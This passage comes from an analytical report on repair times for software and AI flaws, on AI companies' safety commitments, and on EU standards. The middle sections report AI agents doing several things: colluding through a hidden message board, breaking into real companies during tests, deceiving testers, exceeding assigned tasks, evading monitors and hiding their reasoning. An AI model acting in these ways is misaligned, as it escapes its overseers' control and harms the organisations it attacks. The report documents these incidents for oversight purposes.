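A partial fix can make a hazard manageable if the remaining risk is acceptable for the intended use. A 2% chance of a successful attack may be tolerable for an agent that compares prices but far too high for one that can change prescriptions. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

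## How quickly reported flaws are repaired

Repair speed is easiest to measure in ordinary software, where a flaw usually sits in particular lines of code and the program's maintainer (the company or volunteer group that looks after it) releases a corrected version on a known date. AI has also made such flaws much easier to find. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Software therefore provides early evidence of how faster discovery affects repair.

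### Disclosure deadlines

Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maintainer and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline, commonly 90 days. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings on to software vendors, allows 120 days. The delay gives users a chance to protect themselves before publication alerts attackers, and the deadline gives the maintainer a reason to hurry.

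From January 2027, Anthropic will set much shorter deadlines for the flaws its models find. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, maintainers will normally have 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. They can ask for 14 more days if they are making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days.

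The older deadlines assume that nobody else will find the flaw while the maintainer works on it, which used to be a fair assumption. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in software security, cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. But in October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, within six weeks of one another, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. A shorter deadline limits this exposure, but the maintainer has to meet it with the same number of engineers.

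### A decade of steady repair times

Thirty days is less than a third of the time a typical repair has taken. In a sample of 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It stayed in that range in 2026 even though publicly recorded flaws more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The share rated critical or high also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July–October 2026.

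These medians include only the flaws that vendors fixed, so they have the same weakness as the imaginary company's average, which left out its six open cases. Lbath and colleagues conclude that vendors have kept meeting the 120-day deadline, but this is true only of the typical case. In a year with a median of 119 days, about half the repairs took at least that long. The median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series. It is based on 28 repairs over six weeks, too few to establish a trend, but it might be an early sign of a growing backlog.

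Google has become somewhat faster at repairing flaws in its Chrome browser. The median repair time for flaws reported by outsiders was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Reports that named an AI system as the finder took 16 to 26 days. These reports may have more often included a working demonstration or a suggested patch, or they may have concerned simpler mistakes, but the figures don't show which.

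A quick patch may also be incomplete. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw.

### Why most bulk reports stay open

Whether a maintainer fixes a flaw at all seems to depend partly on how it is reported. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that send a few carefully chosen reports with programmes that send hundreds or thousands. Big Sleep is Google's AI agent for finding flaws, and Project Zero is a team of Google researchers.

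| Programme | How reports arrive | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, to 2021 | Built into the project's own work | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% within 90 days |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, to October 2026 | Selected | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| syzbot, 2019–2023 | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% within 90 days |
| XBOW, to June 2025 | In bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
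| Patch the Planet, to November 2026 | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, checked by outside firms, to November 2026 | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly, to November 2026 | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The gap predates today's AI, since syzbot, an automatic tester for the Linux operating system, had a low repair rate years ago. The programmes also differ in which software they test, how serious the flaws are and how long maintainers have had to respond. Lbath and colleagues therefore warn against attributing the whole difference to how the reports were sent.

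Anthropic's own totals give some idea of how much the age of the reports matters. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, quoted the company's count for 22 May: 1,596 flaws reported to open-source projects (whose code anyone can read and reuse) and 97 patched. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches. Many of the newer reports were only weeks old. But suppose every one of the 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Maintainers would still have fixed only 39% of those older flaws after more than five months:

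629 / 1,596 ≈ 0.39

The true share is probably lower, because some of the patches must have gone to newer reports. So the age of the reports does not explain most of the gap.

Between the two dates, the share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number still open tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Anthropic was reporting about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers were patching about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

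Not every open report is a neglected hazard. The reports that Anthropic sent directly were not independently checked and may include false alarms, and a maintainer may reasonably decide that a real flaw is too minor to fix. The patch count also seems to include fixes that Anthropic's reports did not prompt. The security company VulnCheck found several cases in which the patch seemed to predate the report.

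Flaws can also be delayed before they are reported to maintainers. Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. The company says this human review is what limits the pace, and that it has not yet had the capacity to report many of the confirmed flaws.

### Project Glasswing

Large companies that search their own code are better placed to fix flaws, because the people who find them work alongside the people who can fix them. Project Glasswing is the best test of how well they do this. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave 12 launch partners, including itself, Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They could use it to defend their own software and open-source code. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations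 joined in June.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the change in disclosures at these 13 firms with the change at 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. This removes the effect of any permanent difference between the groups, such as size, but assumes that disclosures in both would otherwise have grown at the same rate. The groups' trends did not differ significantly in the months before the partners got access, and Mosk found no effect when he repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier.

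Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120%, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Their disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. In a second comparison, with 26 large firms from outside China, the increase was about 40% and less certain. That comparison stops at the end of May because some of the 26 firms may have gained access in June, so it misses the months in which disclosures rose most.

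Mosk then asked whether human engineers had become the bottleneck. If they had, fixes should have slowed as the number of flaws grew. Relative to other vendors, the Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The groups that package Linux for users, whose security teams did not have the model, still took a median of one day to ship a fix for a Glasswing firm's flaw.

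The answer is no for flaws that vendors fixed and disclosed, but the data don't include the rest. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month. Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that pace, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months. Mosk accepts that repair capacity may be limiting what companies can disclose.

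It is also too early to say how much harm the extra repairs prevented. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' newly disclosed flaws a month both before and after the launch, though Mosk's counts are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall. It seems attackers had not found the extra flaws, and fixing them may prevent later attacks.

Mosk and Lbath and colleagues both found that software vendors received far more reports of flaws in 2026 without taking noticeably longer to repair the ones they fixed. Their agreement is less reassuring than two independent findings would be, because both studies take vendors' repair times from the Zero Day Initiative. The researchers also agree that the strain is likely to be among flaws that companies have found but not disclosed and reports sent in bulk to outside maintainers. Narayanan and Kapoor's precedent from software security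 therefore holds up well for rich companies repairing their own products, but much less well for the open-source projects those products often depend on.

### From patch to installation

A patch protects only the people who install it. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon estimate that organisations fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025. These flaws are the most urgent because attackers are already using them. An older study found that a patch could take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines in a company.

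Automatic updates get patches installed faster. In research that Lbath and colleagues cite, silent updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, while manual updates took 41 days. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details, to give users time to install it. At those speeds, about half of users would still be exposed after 30 days.

Attackers may not need the details anyway, because they can compare the old and new code to work out what the patch corrected. Claude Mythos Preview has written working attacks on browser software from public patches within hours. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public at each release. Real attacks have not sped up to match. Among the flaws that the American cybersecurity agency listed as exploited within 90 days of publication,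 the median delay from publication to listing has been two to five days every year since 2022.

Replacing a flawed component that thousands of programs share can take decades. Boaz Barak cites MD5, a formula for checking files. Many systems still used it in 2020, 24 years after researchers had found weaknesses in it. No single maintainer could remove it everywhere, because each system's owner had to replace it separately. AI models can share flaws too, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on several others.

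### Where to report a flaw in an AI system

Someone who discovers such a jailbreak may struggle to find out where to report it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies that 264 companies selling AI products had in 2025. They found that 64% had a channel for reporting security flaws, though 21 companies offered only an e-mail address or similar contact. Only 18% explicitly mentioned flaws specific to AI. Among companies that provide the models themselves, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI-specific flaws.

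A company with a reporting channel may not accept every kind of report. All the policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Prompt injection was eligible in ten policies and excluded in four, while jailbreaks were eligible in three and excluded in eight. Of the seven policies that mentioned hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), six excluded them. In the invented pharmacy case, the nurse's report of wrong doses in Welsh might well be out of scope.

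The companies gave several reasons. Some said the behaviour was expected, could not be reproduced reliably or had no clear effect on security. Google wrote that fully preventing jailbreaks might be infeasible, which is consistent with the partial fixes available so far. Bug bounties reward people for finding flaws the company can repair, so they are an awkward way to handle flaws that engineers can only make rarer.

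A company may still want to hear about flaws that its security programme excludes. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of its models but gives a separate e-mail address for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* provides a form for jailbreaks that consistently get past safeguards on biological threats. Someone who finds a flaw has to work out whether to use the security programme, the e-mail address or the form.

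Reporting becomes more confusing when a flaw affects several companies. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that some of these systems existed. The forms had between seven and 53 fields and used incompatible categories. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect the competitors' models. If a researcher tells only one company, the others may never hear about the flaw. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that developers need a process for telling one another about significant risks and how to reduce them.

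Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, to reduce this work. A person reporting a flaw fills in one form with six required fields and can send the resulting report to several developers, incident databases and security agencies at once. This should help with discovery and acceptance, the first two steps towards a fix. The project has not yet measured whether the tool leads companies to repair flaws sooner.

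### What a time-to-fix series for AI would need

No series comparable to the Zero Day Initiative's exists for flaws in AI models, partly because outsiders rarely know when a developer received a report. For ordinary software, the Zero Day Initiative records that date itself and later publishes it, so researchers don't have to rely on the vendor. FLARE-AI, as designed, does not provide these dates because it keeps no central store of reports, so the organisations that receive the reports would have to record and publish them.

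The end date is even harder to determine. A patch for ordinary software has a release date, but a developer usually makes a model's flaw less frequent without removing it, and the flaw may return in the next model. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic ChatGPT update three days after release, but models still show the general tendency toward sycophancy that researchers measured in 2022. The time to fix is either three days or more than four years, depending on whether the flaw is taken to be that update's behavior or the general tendency.

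A useful series would therefore need a target for each flaw, agreed before the repair begins. Suppose a researcher reports on 1 March that a jailbreak works in 40% of attempts, and the agreed target is 1%. The developer cuts the rate to 5% by 10 April and to 0.8% by 20 June. The partial fix has then taken 40 days, and reaching the target has taken 111. If the jailbreak works in 12% of attempts on a new model in September, the case reopens.

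Testers would have to vary the wording of the jailbreak and keep some versions secret, as Gray Swan does with its test questions. They would also need to know exactly which system they were testing. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model's version and how the user reached it, such as through a website or another company's app, but most forms ask only for the model's name. If several developers' models share a flaw, each developer would need its own start and end dates under a common case number. Cases that never reach the target would have to stay in the series, recorded as taking at least the number of days observed so far.

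A coordinator trusted by both researchers and developers could start with one type of flaw, such as jailbreaks for dangerous biological information, and publish the dates and success rates without revealing the jailbreaks.

### What incident counts can show

Most existing figures for AI count harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics, gives 233 recorded incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. These counts come from the AI Incident Database, which Richards and colleagues also analysed.

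More people used AI in more ways, and journalists paid more attention to its failures, so the 55% rise in recorded incidents does not mean that AI became 55% more dangerous. The database's editors review submissions by hand, which favours English-language news and prominent cases, and they keep adding incidents to past years. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, separately collects news reports in many languages automatically, and it counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. Both totals have risen sharply, but they differ so much because they depend on how thoroughly each source searches for incidents.

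In a business survey in the same AI Index, the share reporting any AI incident was 8% in both years, but among the businesses that reported one, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

Even a perfect count of incidents would not measure repair, because the number of incidents also rises as AI systems are used more. The databases could measure the speed of repair only if they recorded when each company learned of the cause of an incident and when it removed that cause, and companies rarely publish either date.

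## Whether AI companies act on what they know

AI companies rarely publish when they learned of a problem or when they fixed it, so outsiders judge them mostly on whether they keep their public promises and on what they do when a safety problem threatens to delay a product. In the broadest check so far, companies could show they had kept about half of their promises. In 2026 some of them also accepted delays and extra costs for safety, but there is still little independent evidence that the resulting changes work.

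### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models, protecting model weights and reporting limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got credit only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

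The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The averages hide large differences between promises:

| Promise | Companies credited, out of 16 |
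|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety practices | 16 |
| Advance AI safety research | 12 |
| Join a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 |
| Test models for every type of risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Share non-public information about risks with the government | 2 |
| Give its trust and safety team real resources or authority | 2 |
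| Help the public understand the technology | 0 |

Twelve companies earned credit for advancing safety research, but only five, all among the twelve, earned credit for reporting safety evaluations. The other seven earned credit for research without showing how safe their own models were. This is direct evidence against treating a company's research as a sign that it deals with its own hazards. A company can improve its image by publishing research even if it doesn't report safety evaluations that might embarrass it.

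The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. The promise to advance research was so vague that Wang and colleagues gave credit for modest steps, and some of the seven companies don't build leading models, so they have less to evaluate. A score of zero also means only that the researchers found no public evidence. But even the five companies that published evaluations may not have fixed the flaws they reported.

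Secrecy matters most for the protection of model weights, since describing defences in detail may help thieves. The average score there was 17% or 23%, depending on whether Palantir earned credit, which the paper reports inconsistently. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated images and sound, is inflated because half of the companies made no models that generate either and still got full marks.

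The scores also can't show whether the promises changed the companies' behaviour, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Companies have since made more voluntary promises in the White House accord of September 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the latest comparable scorecard, although its questions differ. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also in the previous edition, four received a lower grade and one a higher grade.

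Letter grades depend on how strict the graders are, and the institute is not a neutral party. Its chair, Max Tegmark, says AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index's findings about who can stop a release are more useful than its grades. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure linking a breached danger threshold to a release decision. Kroll and colleagues list safety reviewers without a veto as a warning sign.

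### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic called it a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

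Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. The research organisation RAND describes its own highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

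Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced a costly pause. The commitment was also weaker than many people believed. A footnote in later versions let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent ones was about to reach the same threshold, and Anthropic did not correct people who thought the commitment was binding.

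Anthropic kept the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. It turned some stricter measures, including protection against theft of its model weights by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry. It replaced the promised pause with a list of non-binding safety goals and a report, every three to six months, on the overall risk from its models. Outside review of those reports is mandatory only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework", as Williams and Freund put it. They disliked the change at first but came to think honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

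That is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but it also means that one of the companies most worried about AI did not expect to be able to hold back alone. The old policy also has the better record so far. Anthropic says the policy led it to build the filters that now block dangerous biological and chemical requests. No comparable evidence yet shows that the replacement's public goals and risk reports lead to safeguards the company would not have built anyway. The replacement is also still changing, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July.

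### Models that attacked real companies during tests

Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that OpenAI could have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face with known control methods. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI staff later revealed that the agents had worked together for months before the attack, leaving one another notes on a message board that employees did not know existed. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called keeping track of what agents do "101 of agent monitoring", but OpenAI had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads".

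Other companies had similar failures. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic found that its own models had also entered real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta confirmed a similar case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google's models entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*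 (September 2026).

Four leading developers disclosed the same kind of failure within about two months, probably because of a weakness in how the industry runs its tests rather than one careless team. The timing also suggests that some of these break-ins would have stayed unknown if OpenAI had not disclosed its own.

OpenAI's response was substantial but narrower than the headlines implied. For two weeks, it stopped *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that this is much less than a pause in AI development. Tighter security for research still caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training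 run on hold over cyber risks*.

By November OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It also trained models without an internet connection and could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports. The wider monitoring is probably the more important change, because stopping a model quickly only helps once someone has noticed a problem, and the agents' message board went unnoticed for months.

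Independent evidence on whether these changes work is only starting to arrive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company. A year without another known break-in would be encouraging, but the agents could also have become better at hiding.

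Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic had already disclosed that its own models had broken into real systems, so the claim was hard to accept without outside testing.

### Astra and its cancelled successor

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down that August. Its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, committed it to pausing development of a model that reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Early tests suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached it. According to Fortune, OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development for safety reasons.

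On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that GPT-6 Astra did meet the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said the model needed stronger safeguards, and it released the model that month.

Here a threshold written in advance seems to have led to a delay, which is some evidence that such policies can affect what companies do. The evidence is weak because the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier and might have made OpenAI slow down without any policy. The delay was also short. OpenAI released Astra about a month after announcing the slowdown, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August.

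At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model showed high levels of deception in internal tests and went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. This is the clearest case of a company giving up a product over a known problem. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In the sycophancy case a year and a half earlier, OpenAI had released the update first and withdrawn it after users complained.

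It is less clear how much the decision cost OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old, so the company still had a new product to sell. Customers also don't want an agent that lies to them or opens applications without permission, so releasing the model might have been bad business as well as unsafe. A harder test would be whether a company fixes a hazard that customers never notice, such as weak protection of model weights.

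GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. That is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI had fixed the problem, because the model also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to its system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

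Cancelling a release also does nothing about hazards inside the company. For example, unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI's guidelines are an early version of the affirmative safety that some supporters of regulation want, but the company describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

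### Whether companies are unwilling or unable

Some former employees of AI companies think the companies are not doing enough about safety. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

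In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the dropped pause commitment. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists Pinker, Tegmark and the computer scientist Judea Pearl among the signers. Pinker remains sceptical of forecasts of extinction, so people can evidently distrust a company's conduct without accepting those forecasts. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, which shows how widespread the distrust is, but most signers have no inside knowledge of the company.

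Six days later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees feared executives would put profit first, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The sources are anonymous and few compared with the companies' total staff, so the article can't show how common these fears are.

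An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson cited a recent delay in training a model, which Anthropic accepted in order to improve security.

These critics complain both that companies choose not to use remedies they have and that adequate remedies don't exist. The Hugging Face case mostly supports the first complaint, because OpenAI knew how to monitor agents but did so for only some of its work. The second fits the most advanced models better. According to Mills, researchers have not found a technical way to control them, and some of these models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for their monitors. A company can't be blamed for not adopting a fix that nobody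 has invented, but it can decide whether to build a more powerful model before the fix exists, so the lack of a remedy doesn't fully explain its choices.

### Why a company might not wait

If a company delays a model to fix it, it may lose sales, staff and investors to rivals that don't delay theirs. But releasing a dangerous model may expose it to lawsuits, drive away customers and damage its reputation.

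Suppose a company finds a serious flaw that would take a month to fix. If it waits while its rivals release their models on time, it loses $1 billion in sales. If the rivals wait too, it loses only $200 million. Releasing the model without the fix carries a 5% chance of an accident that would cost the company $10 billion, so its expected loss from going ahead is

0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million

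A company that cares only about money will delay a model to fix a flaw if its rivals also wait, but will release it unfixed if they don't. Every company may think this way, so all of them can end up releasing flawed models even though each would have preferred that everyone wait a month.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, so it proposes common safety checks that all developers would have to pass before going beyond agreed limits on capability. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. The proposal doesn't specify exactly where the first limit would be or how a company would pass the check.

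The other solution is to make accidents more expensive for the company that causes them. Suppose the same accident would do $50 billion of damage, most of it to people outside the company. If the company had to pay for all of it, its expected loss from an early release would rise to $2.5 billion, and it would fix the flaw whatever its rivals did. *Strict liability* would move companies closer to paying for all the damage they cause, because they would have to pay even when nobody could prove they were careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could hold back openly released models, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last could happen because a company that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to provide the service itself.

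Liability already puts some pressure on companies. The Future of Life Institute notes a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. But many of the worst hazards have not yet caused harm that anyone could sue over.

Customers also demand some safety measures more than others. Business customers will probably push hard for agents that stay within their instructions, because they are harmed when an agent does not. They have much less reason to pay for protection against the theft of a model, which might be used to attack somebody else. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored reported what their models could do, which helps to sell them, but most could show nothing on the security of their model weights.

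Anthropic and OpenAI both want people to see them as careful, which gives them a reason to pause, publish their policies and let assessors in. But it also gives them a reason to describe their safeguards generously and to avoid looking for problems they would then have to disclose.

### Repairs that nobody outside sees

All of this evidence comes from promises, leaks and decisions large enough to become public. Developers also find and fix faults during training, before release, and outsiders rarely learn of these fixes. The public record may make companies look less responsive than they are. Even the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public because The Wall Street Journal reported it, and OpenAI then confirmed it. Without that report, outsiders might have noticed only that no new model appeared in October.

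The record misses failures in the same way. If a company finds a hazard, accepts it and says nothing, and no accident follows, nobody outside will know. Calculating a closure rate would require knowing how many serious problems each company's tests found, how many it fixed before release and how many it knowingly accepted. Neither scorecard contains those figures.

A company with no publicly reported incidents is not necessarily safe. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed embarrassing incidents partly because they searched their own records. A developer that has reported no break-ins may have better controls than they do, or it may never have checked its records.

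## Whether regulators and standards bodies act on known AI risks

A government can order a company to search its records and report what it finds, so regulation could reveal hazards that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. Since 2021, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written several AI rules, each in less than the nearly eight years that an American workplace rule has taken on average. Applying these rules has gone worse. The European Union postponed some of its most demanding requirements, New York City hardly enforced its law on hiring software, and California's reporting rule did not cover the best-known AI incident of 2026.

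### Europe's wait for standards

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. Providers of *high-risk* systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, have the most extensive duties. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives the examples of AI used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

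The Act requires providers, in general terms, to manage risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight, but the technical detail comes from harmonised standards. The *General FAQ* of the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains that the Commission asks recognised standards bodies to turn the legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the Commission has cited a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers can comply in other ways, but they then have to decide for themselves how much human oversight is enough, without knowing whether a regulator will agree.

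The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two linked associations of national standards organisations. The original deadline was April 2025 according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, but August 2025 according to Euronews (2025). The standards were not ready, and the Commission set a new deadline of August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to begin. Even if the standards had met that deadline, providers would have had almost no time to apply them.

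The presentation gives several reasons for the delay. The subject was new and technically complex, and people from more than 20 countries had to agree. Many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The participants included consumer groups, researchers and small firms as well as large companies. That range probably makes it harder for one industry to dominate, but it also slows agreement.

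In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a draft with a positive result at the consultation stage could skip the final vote, and the drafters would deal with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but a standard may come out with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

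CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The October date was 41 months after the Commission's request and 18 months after the original deadline. The standard covers quality management, or how a provider organises, documents and controls its work over a system's life. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are due to follow. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several are now expected only by April 2027, and that the Commission is drafting guidelines in case they are late again.

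### What the EU postponed and what it banned

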